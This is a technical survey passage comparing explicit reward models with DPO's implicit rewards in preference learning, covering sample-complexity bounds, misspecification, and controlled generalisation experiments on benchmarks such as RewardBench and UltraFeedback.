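Most error bounds assume that the true reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a fixed set of d features, which are numbers describing the output. In a language model, the features could be the entries of the final internal representation (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Learning the reward then means estimating d weights from n comparisons, and the squared error in the reward differences is d/n up to an unspecified constant factor. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of pairs needed for the same accuracy. No estimator can beat this rate in the worst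 case, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, used this setting to compare RLHF with DPO. They assume Bradley-Terry labels, true rewards between 0 and 1, a reward with d_R features, and a policy whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d_P features. They also assume that each method solves its optimisation problem exactly. Their measure is the average true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, this gap is of order

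√(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

For 1,000 features in both models and β = 0.1, the formulas give the following values.

| Pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

RLHF has the smaller bound when the number of pairs, n, is below d/β², where d is the number of features, and DPO does when n is larger. At β = 0.1, a team with 3,000 pairs would get the smaller bound from DPO only if it needed 30 features or fewer.

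These numbers leave out constants, so only their trend is informative, and for very small datasets not even the trend is. When n is below d and β is at most 1, both formulas give more than 1. No gap can exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds can't show which method has the smaller gap. Nika and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RLHF has the smaller gap when n is below d, which they consider the usual case for large language models. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows when the pairs barely vary along some combination of features, as when all the comparisons are about cooking. The DPO bound holds only above a minimum n, which rises as β shrinks.

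The choice of β matters more for DPO than for RLHF here. A small β increases d_P / (βn), while a large one keeps the policy close to the reference model and so limits the reward it can reach. Nika and colleagues find that the best β is of order √(d_P / n), which turns DPO's bound into √(d_P / n). With a hundredth of the labels, the best β is therefore about ten times as large. At this setting, the DPO and RLHF bounds differ only in the number of features, which favours RLHF if the reward is simpler than the policy. Nika and colleagues also extend the bounds to tasks with a sequence of decisions, where they expect simpler rewards to be common.

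When the reward model and the policy use the same features, the two methods give the same policy. Let the policy be proportional to π_ref × exp(θ · ψ), where ψ is the list of features and θ the list of weights. The implicit-reward margin between two outputs is then βθ · (difference in features), because the normalising constant cancels. An explicit reward of βθ · ψ has the same margin. Both methods therefore fit the same logistic regression, and the best policy for the fitted reward is the one DPO finds. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods have the same sample complexity in this model, which they call a linear bandit because it treats the whole output as one choice. So when the features are shared and β is equal, the difference between Nika and colleagues' two formulas must come from how they derived them.

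### A reward that depends on few features

Annotators may care about only a few features. If just k of the d weights are non-zero, the reward is called sparse, and Yao and colleagues show that the best achievable error falls to order (k/n) × log(d/k). The logarithm appears because the learner must also find out which k features matter. With d = 4,096 features, k = 200 of them relevant, and n = 10,000 pairs, d/n is 0.41 and the sparse rate is 0.06.

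Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which an explicit reward model can use this sparsity and DPO can't. The policy writes two tokens, a and then b, and the true reward is

r(a, b) = β × [s · ψ(a) + first entry of ψ(a, b)].

Here s has only k non-zero weights. The features of the second token depend on its context. Their first entry also includes the term t · ψ(a), where any of the weights in t may be non-zero. The error is the squared difference between the true and estimated margins, averaged over the training pairs.

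| Learner | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Reward model restricted to the best k features | k log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights | √(k log d / n) |
| DPO | d / n |

Both models can represent the right answer exactly, so they differ only in how many pairs it takes to find it.

### Why the policy loses the sparsity

An explicit reward model scores a finished output and can assign each token its own reward. A policy has to express the same reward through next-token probabilities, which must sum to 1 at every step.

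Suppose β = 1 and the reference model generates two tokens, first A or B and then x or y, each with probability 0.5. Only the second token is rewarded, and its reward is 2 after A and 0 after B, whether it is x or y. Because x and y have equal rewards, their probabilities stay at 0.5 under the best policy, and the reward instead raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88.

In the terms used by *From r to Q*, the first token's probability must reflect the value of the text it begins, which depends on the reference model. Suppose that after the first token A, continuation x earns a reward of 2 and all others earn 0. If the reference model follows A with x 90% of the time, the value after A is log(0.9 × e² + 0.1), or about 1.91. At 10%, the value is about 0.49. DPO therefore has to learn different probabilities for A in the two cases, even though the annotators' preferences are identical.

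The same thing happens in Shi and colleagues' task. The term t · ψ(a) adds an equal amount to the score of every possible second token, so it cancels when the policy converts those scores into probabilities. The policy must account for the term in its first-token scores instead, which makes the correct first-token weights s + t. For the explicit reward model, the correct first-token weights are still s, so it has to estimate k numbers, while the policy has to estimate d.

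The argument also seems plausible for responses much longer than two tokens. If annotators simply prefer answers that end with working code, a reward model needs to recognise working code, whereas the policy needs to learn which opening sentences the reference model tends to continue with working code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this extra knowledge is useful because it supplies the token-level scores behind implicit process rewards, but they regard the larger number of pairs needed to learn it as a drawback.

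Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even when the policy almost never writes a correct answer. They multiply the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly δ above that of every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct answer has grown by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a chance of one in a trillion becomes at best one in 45 million. This result concerns whether a policy can represent such a ranking, so it is compatible with the sparse task, which concerns how many pairs it takes to learn one.

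### How far the two-token result reaches

The theorem's main weakness for a team with few labels is that its lower bound on DPO's error applies only to large datasets. Shi and colleagues prove that the error is at least of order d/n, but only when the number of pairs n is at least of order d², ignoring logarithms. With d = 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million pairs. At that size d/n is about 0.0002, so both DPO and the reward model are already very accurate. With 3,000 pairs, the theorem doesn't rule out DPO doing as well as the reward model. Its assumptions don't even hold there, since they require n to be at least of order d.

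To get the rate k log d / n, the reward model's training has to find the best subset of k features. There are more than 10^340 ways to choose 200 features out of 4,096, which is too many to search. The penalty on absolute weights is practical, but its guarantee is only √(k log d / n), which is about 38 times as large as d/n at 17 million pairs and k = 172. So the theorem doesn't show that this practical estimator beats DPO in the range where the lower bound on DPO holds.

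Yao and colleagues prove a near-optimal rate for the same kind of penalty under mild extra assumptions about the features, and sparsity-aware methods needed fewer samples in their experiments. But developers usually train reward models without a subset search or this penalty.

The potential size of the advantage depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model on frozen features used 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights. With 4,096 features, that puts k between 172 and 307, so d/n is only about 1.6 to 3 times k log d / n. Under the sharper rate, which uses log(d/k), the ratio is about 5 to 7.5. The unknown constants could increase this advantage or eliminate it.

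The corresponding theorem about policies applies over an even narrower range. It bounds RLHF's shortfall from the best policy above by order √(kd log d / n) and DPO's below by order d²/n, again only for n of order d² or more. With k = 172, the two expressions are 0.59 and 1 at 17 million pairs. The DPO expression falls faster, and the two are equal at about 48 million pairs. But the formal condition on n includes an extra factor of log d, so the theorem starts to apply only at about 140 million pairs, where the DPO expression is already the smaller one. For these values of k and d, the theorem may therefore not guarantee RLHF any advantage.

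Finally, the construction favours the explicit reward model. Shi and colleagues give both learners the correct weights for the second token, whose features already contain t · ψ(a). The explicit model therefore doesn't have to learn the complicated part of the reward, while normalisation removes that part from the implicit model. In the training data, the second token always repeats the first. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are tailored to the task and that the theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens. The case that implicit reward models have a general disadvantage thus depends on the argument about value functions, which seems sound, and on experiments, including a small one of their own that varies the number of pairs.

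### When a model cannot represent the right answer

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth, and more labels can't remove the resulting error. Shi and colleagues worked out which method performs best with unlimited data when the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified, judging a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
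|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too simple, RLHF loses information when it compresses the comparisons into a reward, while DPO fits the policy to them directly. Nika and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their bounds. When the true reward is not linear, the RLHF bound has an extra constant term that doesn't shrink with more data, whereas lowering β as the data grow can reduce the extra term in the DPO bound.

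If the policy model is too simple, RLHF has the advantage. It learns the correct reward and then looks for the best available policy. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the annotators' choices, and that policy may perform worse. When both the reward model and the policy model are misspecified but can express the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well. In that case, an online version of DPO, which gets labels for new outputs from the current policy, can outperform both.

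Shi and colleagues checked this pattern with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the reward model's last block and scoring layer. Both results matched the theory, although the models were small and the restrictions artificial.

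They also argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be misspecified, because it has to capture the value function as well as the reward. This would help explain why developers often manage with a reward model much smaller than the policy. In a well-known case from 2022, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. Scarce labels have a similar effect to misspecification, since a reward estimated from few pairs is also wrong, but more pairs can correct that error.

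*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* examines policies too simple to express the true reward. It proves that DPO picks the implicit reward, among those the policy can express, whose predicted preference rates are closest to the annotators' true rates. Closeness is averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights don't matter, because that reward fits every pair perfectly. Otherwise the policy has to fit some pairs badly, and which ones depends on the weights.

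The paper's example has three outputs with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make output 1 more likely relative to output 3 without making output 2 less likely. The reference model has θ = 0. With β = 1 and unlimited labels, DPO gives these results.

| | True reward | Reference | DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | DPO, all three pairs equally common |
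|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Output 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Output 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.17 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between outputs 1 and 3, DPO sets θ to about 1, which matches the reward difference between them. The resulting policy almost never produces the best output and is worse than the reference model. The annotators' preferences are the same in both DPO columns, and only the mix of pairs differs. RLHF with a correct reward model can't lower the average reward, because it can always leave the policy unchanged.

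A dataset of 3,000 pairs will often be unbalanced in this way by chance. A real language model also shares parameters between outputs, as the toy policy does, but it has billions of parameters rather than one, so experiments are needed to find out how often the same trade-off is forced.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds free variables to the scores in the DPO loss. It restricts them to changes in reward that, to a first approximation, don't affect which policy RLHF would choose. In the example, such a change adds the same amount to outputs 1 and 2 and any amount to output 3. Adding 2.5 to outputs 1 and 2 and 1 to output 3 lets θ = −0.5 reproduce all three rewards exactly, and the policy then favours output 2. The paper reports that AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences better than DPO did. With few labels, though, the free variables may make it easier to fit labelling mistakes. AuxDPO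 also still needs some comparisons that involve output 2.

### What one training pair does to an unseen output

Error bounds take the features as given and provide little information about the effect of wording. Razin and colleagues instead calculate how one small gradient step on one training pair changes the score of a new output. They freeze the network's internal representations, so the step changes only the scoring weights of an explicit reward model or the token vectors of an implicit one.

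For an explicit reward model, the change in the new output's score is

η × g × h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)].

Here η is the learning rate and g = 1 − sigmoid(m) is the pair's weight in the logistic loss. Each h is the network's representation after processing the input and the whole output. A new output gains if its representation points more towards the chosen output's than towards the rejected one's. Its words affect this only through the representation, which usually reflects meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen output should also gain.

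For an implicit reward, the change depends on every combination of a token in the new output and a token in the training pair:

η × g × β² × [Σ ρ(new token, chosen token) × h(before new token) · h(before chosen token) − the same sum for the rejected output].

The representations are now those of the text just before each token, because that is where the model predicts the token. The factor β appears twice because it scales both the training step and the score. This formula leaves out terms of order η², which are small when the learning rate is small. The formula for the explicit reward is exact, because that score is linear in the weights that the step changes. The new element is the coefficient ρ, which for two tokens u and v is

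ρ(u, v) = [1 if u and v are the same token, otherwise 0] − P(u in v's place) − P(v in u's place) + overlap.

The overlap is the dot product of the two next-token distributions. If the tokens are identical, ρ is positive, and the new output's score rises because it resembles the chosen one, as with an explicit reward. If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each would have fitted well in the other's place, as synonyms do. Training on a chosen output can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

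Suppose the input is "Was the film worth seeing?", the chosen output is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". Before the step, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "No" 0.3, "Sure" 0.2 and "Nope" 0.1. The overlap is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. For "Sure", ρ is 0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3 against "Yes" and 0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 = −0.2 against "No", so the difference is −0.1. All four outputs follow the same text, so they share the same "before" representation, and we can set its squared length to 1.

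For the explicit model, suppose the representations after the output are (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No", (0.8, 1) for "Sure" and (−0.9, 1) for "Nope". These numbers are invented, and the first coordinate stands for approval.

| Output | Change in implicit reward, in units of ηgβ² | Change in explicit reward, in units of ηg |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| No (rejected) | −1.1 | −2.0 |
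| Sure | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Nope | −0.1 | −1.8 |

The explicit and implicit reward models both learn the training pair, but only the explicit model learns anything about "Sure" and "Nope". The implicit rewards of these two outputs fall by the same amount, so "Sure" scores lower after training even though it means the same as the chosen output.

### Tokens that never appear in training

The log-probability ratios of "Sure" and "Nope" to the reference model stay equal however long training lasts. Each training step adds a multiple of h to the vector for "Yes", subtracts the same multiple from the vector for "No", and leaves every other token's vector unchanged. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change only because all the probabilities must add up to 1, which multiplies both by the same factor.

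Razin and colleagues prove a theorem that assumes the representations are frozen, every training output is a single token, both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. Under these assumptions, the implicit reward has a ranking accuracy of exactly 0.5 on any test set whose outputs are single tokens absent from the training outputs, because every such pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. This holds at every training step, regardless of the quality of the representations or the number of labelled pairs.

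The explicit reward model can do better. As training continues, the direction of its weights approaches that of the separator, the smallest weights that score the preferred response in every training pair at least 1 higher than the rejected one. The model will eventually rank correctly every test pair that the separator does. In the example, the separator is (0.5, 0), which gives "Sure" 0.4 and "Nope" −0.45. But this result depends on how the network represents the responses. If it had represented "Sure" as more negative than "Nope", the explicit model would have ranked the pair wrongly, which is worse than a tie.

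The theorem describes an extreme case. Nobody should expect an accuracy of 0.5 from ordinary DPO, because it also changes the representations. Those changes could raise the score of "Sure" relative to "Nope", but they can also raise the score of a wrong response, as in the earlier example where training on "No" against "Never" raised the score of "Yes". Razin and colleagues argue that these changes don't cancel the dependence on tokens, because implicit rewards also did worse on paraphrases in their experiments, where they trained every parameter.

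The result is weaker still for longer outputs. Two answers of 200 tokens usually share many words, and each shared word transfers some of the training signal from one answer to the other. That signal may be misleading, since "a good plan" and "not a good plan" share most of their tokens but have opposite meanings.

The number of pairs doesn't appear in the theorem, but it matters indirectly because a smaller dataset contains fewer distinct words, so new outputs will include more words that are not in it. More labels should therefore help an implicit reward partly by covering more words. An explicit reward model can sometimes get the same benefit from representations the network learned before preference training. Neither this theorem nor the error bounds gives the number of labels needed to match that benefit.

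### Why class labels escape both problems

A classifier that answers "yes" or "no" never has to score an unfamiliar output token. Suppose the team trains on a threatening message x with the label "yes". The step moves the vector for "yes" towards h(x) and the vector for "no" away from it. For a new message x′, the margin in favour of "yes" then changes by

2 × η × g × β² × h(x′) · h(x).

This has the same form as the explicit update, a dot product of two representations. A threat in different words gains if the network represents it similarly. The wording of the input matters only through its representation, so the theorem about unseen tokens doesn't apply.

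The problem of value functions also disappears when the label is a single token, because no later tokens can earn a reward and the policy doesn't have to predict how the reference model would continue. In this case, DPO with frozen representations is the ordinary logistic regression of the linear bandit, where learning an implicit reward model takes the same number of pairs as learning an explicit one.

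This protection depends on keeping the labels fixed. If the team trains with "yes" and "no" and then compares the scores of "threat" and "harmless", both tokens are new, and the frozen model gives them equal scores on every message. The same happens with a 50-topic classifier if some topics appear in no training pair, as either the correct or the rejected label. A rationale before the label also removes the protection, because it may include output tokens that were not in the training pairs.

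## Controlled comparisons of implicit and explicit rewards

The update formulas suggest that an implicit reward will generalise poorly to outputs with unfamiliar words, but they assume frozen representations. Controlled comparisons can avoid that assumption by training every parameter. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, their early results suggested that DPO policies generalised to unfamiliar inputs about as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the researchers called for a fuller study.

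### Ranking pairs from other datasets

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* reported one such study a year later. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both rewards from three chat models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on one dataset at a time: Chatbot Arena, which has about 22,000 conversations in which a user voted between two chatbots; HH-RLHF, which has about 115,000 human comparisons; and UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4. They then tested on unseen pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five others, which included summaries and long answers to questions. The table averages the results over the three models.

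| Training set | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On familiar data, neither reward had an overall advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit reward had a higher average for all nine combinations of model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit reward scored 3 points lower than the explicit reward on average across five settings with distribution shift, and 7 points lower at most.

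The explicit reward models were trained for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and DPO for two passes at 1 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.03. Lin and colleagues chose each combination by searching for the best accuracy on unseen UltraFeedback pairs. Tuning each method separately is fairer than forcing one setting on both, but the extra pass could have hurt the implicit reward on other datasets. The search gives some reassurance, because the explicit version of Gemma-7B scored 81.2% with DPO's learning rate and number of passes, almost the same as its 81.4% with the chosen setting. However, the search measured accuracy only on UltraFeedback, not on the other datasets.

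A new dataset changes several things at once, including the subjects, the models that wrote the outputs and the people or models that labelled them. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. The first trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles labelled by the same annotators. The second kept UltraFeedback's inputs but had Llama-3-8B models write new outputs, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests.

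They also tested whether the difference affects a policy trained on the scores. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then had it write eight outputs for each prompt in a new set. They scored these outputs with one of the two rewards and used the highest- and lowest-scoring output for each prompt as a preference pair in another round of DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

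| Score used to pick pairs | Before DPO | After DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit reward and 1.0 with the implicit one. The implicit reward was still useful, but it produced only about a quarter of the explicit reward's gain. The comparison covers a single small model and reports win rates without a spread across seeds.

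### Public models on shared benchmarks

In the same year, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) published a much broader but far less controlled comparison in *RewardBench*. They collected 2,985 pairs of outputs in which one is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. They tested over 80 public models. Some were explicit reward models, and others were chat models trained with DPO, which they scored by their implicit rewards.

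Explicit reward models had the seven highest scores, led by one with 8 billion parameters at 89.0%. The best DPO model had 12 billion parameters and scored 77.4%. Tülu 2, a DPO model with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.1%, lower than an explicit reward model a tenth of its size.

The difference was largest on older test sets of human preferences, such as votes on Reddit summaries. There, the DPO models among the top 20 scored between 48% and 56%, close to chance, while the explicit reward models scored between 71% and 75%. Some explicit models in the wider comparison had trained on data from the same sources, which gives them an advantage. But Lambert and colleagues note that the Starling models had not trained on such data, and the 34-billion-parameter Starling model still scored 71.4%, so this advantage can't be the whole explanation.

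DPO models did better on the "Chat Hard" pairs, many of which contrast a correct answer with an equally fluent answer to a slightly different question. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO model, scored 70.2% on these pairs, compared with 57.2% for the 34-billion-parameter Starling model. Public models differ in their training data, starting network and size, so neither the general deficit nor this exception can be attributed to the type of score.

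It is also unclear how much a RewardBench score matters for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original benchmark with a harder one that mostly uses new human-written prompts. The scorer must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The 21 best scorers are all explicit reward models or general chat models prompted to act as judges, and none is a DPO model used through its implicit reward.

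Other experiments by Malik and colleagues help to show when a gap in ranking accuracy matters. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, the quality of their picks correlated strongly with their benchmark scores (0.87). Reinforcement learning results depended much less on the benchmark score. When the researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter model against 17 reward models, its average on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60.3, the score DPO reached with the same preference data, whether the reward model had scored 50% or 68% on the benchmark. This held only if the reward model came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Low ranking accuracy is therefore a bigger problem for a team that wants to select or label outputs than for one that only wants a better policy.

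As on the original RewardBench, an explicit reward model outscored an implicit one on *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B had an average accuracy of 55.4% on pairs, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model, scored 68.0%. The best model in the comparison scored 70.0%. Tülu and Skywork both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, which removes one difference between them, but they trained on different preference data.

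### Eight wordings and four paraphrases

Razin and colleagues designed a small experiment to isolate the effect of wording. They took statements from the Persona dataset, which a language model is asked to agree or disagree with, and treated agreement as the preferred answer. They used only four wordings for preferred answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four for rejected ones, such as "My judgement: never". Each of 80 training statements was randomly assigned one preferred and one rejected wording. They then trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on the training statements and 40 new ones.

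With the original wordings, both rewards ranked every pair correctly, including those for new statements. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training statements and 0.019 on the new ones.

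An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the implicit reward had learned nothing about the paraphrases. An accuracy of 0.02 means that it scored disagreement higher about 49 times in 50, so training must have changed the scores consistently in the wrong direction. In the theorem about single-token outputs, two unseen outputs stay tied. Longer unseen outputs can receive different scores because their words compete with, or repeat, different parts of the training outputs.

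The opening words suggest a specific cause. Two of the four rejected wordings begin with "My", and none of the chosen ones do. Both agreeing paraphrases also begin with "My", while both disagreeing ones begin with "I". Training lowers the probability of "My" as a first word, so it lowers the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases.

Suppose "My" becomes 100 times less likely than under the reference model, and "I" becomes 10 times less likely because training has shifted its probability to the chosen openings. The experiment used a β of 0.01, so the first word alone gives disagreement an implicit reward that is higher by 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023. The later words would have to make up that difference, but the ones that convey the meaning, such as "certainly" and "nope", never appeared in training.

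This is an inference from the wordings, since the experiment did not isolate the effect of the first word. If it is right, the result still supports the claim that implicit rewards follow tokens, but the near-zero accuracy partly reflects an unlucky overlap. Paraphrases with other openings might have scored closer to 0.5, or above it. The experiment used two paraphrases on each side, so it covers only four comparisons between wordings, repeated over many statements. It shows that the failure can be almost total, but not how common such failures are.

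The explicit reward's success was predictable before training. Razin and colleagues used the untrained networks' representations of the training answers to compute the separator in their theorem. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in the chat models and about 97% of them in the base models. The networks already represented "certainly" as more like "yes" than like "no", so 80 pairs were enough to find a direction that separates agreement from disagreement.

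### Small training sets of chat and mathematics

In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues used ordinary outputs and small training sets, which makes the results unusually relevant when labels are scarce. They drew 2,000 pairs at random from UltraFeedback after removing any with a prompt or output longer than 512 tokens. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same learning rate and five passes through the data. Each test set had 200 pairs.

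For the token-level shift, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test outputs or translated them into French or Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. For the domain shift, they used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench and mathematics pairs from RewardMATH.

| Test pairs, after training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
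|---|---|---|
| Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Averaged over the three token-level shifts, the explicit reward scored 66.5% and the implicit one 60.2%. Over the three domain shifts, the implicit reward scored higher, at 72.0% against 62.1%. Razin and colleagues got similar patterns with Llama-3.1-8B when they varied the learning rate and β.

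The 10.6-point gap on unseen UltraFeedback pairs matters most to a team that will score outputs like the ones it labelled. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to wording too, because a new answer to a similar request expresses familiar qualities in different words. Both rewards ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, so the implicit reward fit the training data well.

The table supports the explanation about wording less directly than the averages seem to. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation into French lowered them by 10.7 and 3.0 points. So in this experiment the implicit reward was less accurate on reworded outputs mainly because it was already less accurate on the originals. If its scores depended heavily on exact words, we might expect translation to lower its accuracy more than the explicit reward's.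 Its accuracy may have fallen so little in translation because it was already closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Training on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs gave the following results. Here the mathematics pairs from RewardBench count as the token-level shift.

| Test pairs, after training on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
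| UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

This time the two rewards differ greatly on the token-level shift. The implicit reward learned to rank RewardMATH pairs almost perfectly but did no better than chance on mathematics from another source. However, the explicit reward's 98.8% is suspiciously high for an average over six models, one of which has only 1 billion parameters. People wrote the correct solutions in the RewardBench pairs and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a scorer could rank them by style without checking the mathematics. If RewardMATH has a similar difference in style, the explicit reward may have learned it, which would also explain why it did worse on the RewardBench pairs after training on chat.

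Under domain shift, the explicit reward averaged 50.5% and the implicit one 51.7%, but the results for chat and code differed. Neither reward learned anything useful about chat from mathematics. On code, the implicit reward did much better than the explicit one, as it did after training on UltraFeedback.

The implicit reward's advantage on code may come from how the scores are computed. In many of these pairs, the correct and buggy programs differ by only one or two tokens. The token terms before the first difference are identical, so they cancel from the implicit margin, which depends only on the bug and the text after it. An explicit reward model has to detect the same bug from a single representation at the end of the program. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the advantage to future work.

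They did rule out two simpler explanations for the implicit reward's disadvantage elsewhere. One was that an implicit reward sums terms from every position in the output, and partial text might be misleading. To test this, they trained an explicit reward on the average representation over all positions. The other was the implicit reward's use of a reference model, so they trained an implicit reward without one. With Llama-3.1-8B, each variant behaved much like the original reward it was based on.

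A third kind of scorer gives the model the question, the answer and a prompt asking whether the answer is correct, then uses the model's probability of writing "Yes" as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, this scorer reached 71.4% on familiar pairs, 66.6% under token-level shifts and 61.6% under domain shifts, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. Its score is also a token probability, so using token probabilities can't be the problem in itself. The difference is that the answer is part of the input and the scored token is always the same, as with fixed class labels.

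### Whether judging is harder for a model that must also generate

A popular explanation for the gap is that generating a good answer is harder than recognising one. An explicit reward model only has to judge answers, whereas DPO trains one network to both judge and generate them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, defends this view, arguing that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well and that learning is inefficient because DPO adjusts probabilities over a large vocabulary in which most tokens are rare.

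Razin and colleagues tested the explanation on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle only requires looking up its edges, but finding one is believed to be much harder, and no known method does it quickly in every large graph. Their generated graphs each had 10 vertices and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen output listed the vertices in an order that forms such a cycle, and the rejected output listed them in an order that doesn't.

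They trained Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these pairs. On 200 unseen graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. They then asked the policy behind the implicit reward to generate one cycle for each training and test graph, and none of its answers was correct.

Ten vertices allow 181,440 round trips, but a graph with so few edges contains only a tiny fraction of them. The policy could therefore have become many times better at finding cycles without producing any in 1,200 attempts. That doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a policy that almost never succeeds is useless as a generator, yet its implicit reward was nearly perfect. The experiment agrees with their earlier proof that a model can rank well without being able to generate well.

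The experiment also avoids unfamiliar output tokens, because every output lists the same ten numbers. Generation remained hard, but the implicit reward had no disadvantage, as the token explanation predicts.

It doesn't refute everything in the workshop paper, because a larger network might still help DPO with natural language, where the vocabulary is far bigger than ten numbers. But in the UltraFeedback experiments, the models probably weren't too small to fit the objective, since both rewards reached a training loss below 0.04.

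The workshop paper's proposed remedy fits either explanation. The paper removes the log-softmax, which converts a network's raw token scores into log-probabilities, and reports that the implicit reward improves. With the log-softmax, the token probabilities must sum to 1. In the update formula with frozen representations, this constraint produces the negative terms that can lower a synonym's score. Without the log-softmax, a training step on "Yes" would leave the score of "Sure" unchanged instead of lowering it, but wouldn't raise it unless the representations changed too.

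A policy and its implicit reward can also fall short for different reasons. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may help explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes do worse than those trained with RLHF. Their objection concerns only ranking accuracy. The account in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* is also consistent with these experiments, because a model that fits 2,000 labels almost perfectly may still be unable to express the true reward over all outputs.

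### How the two studies fit together

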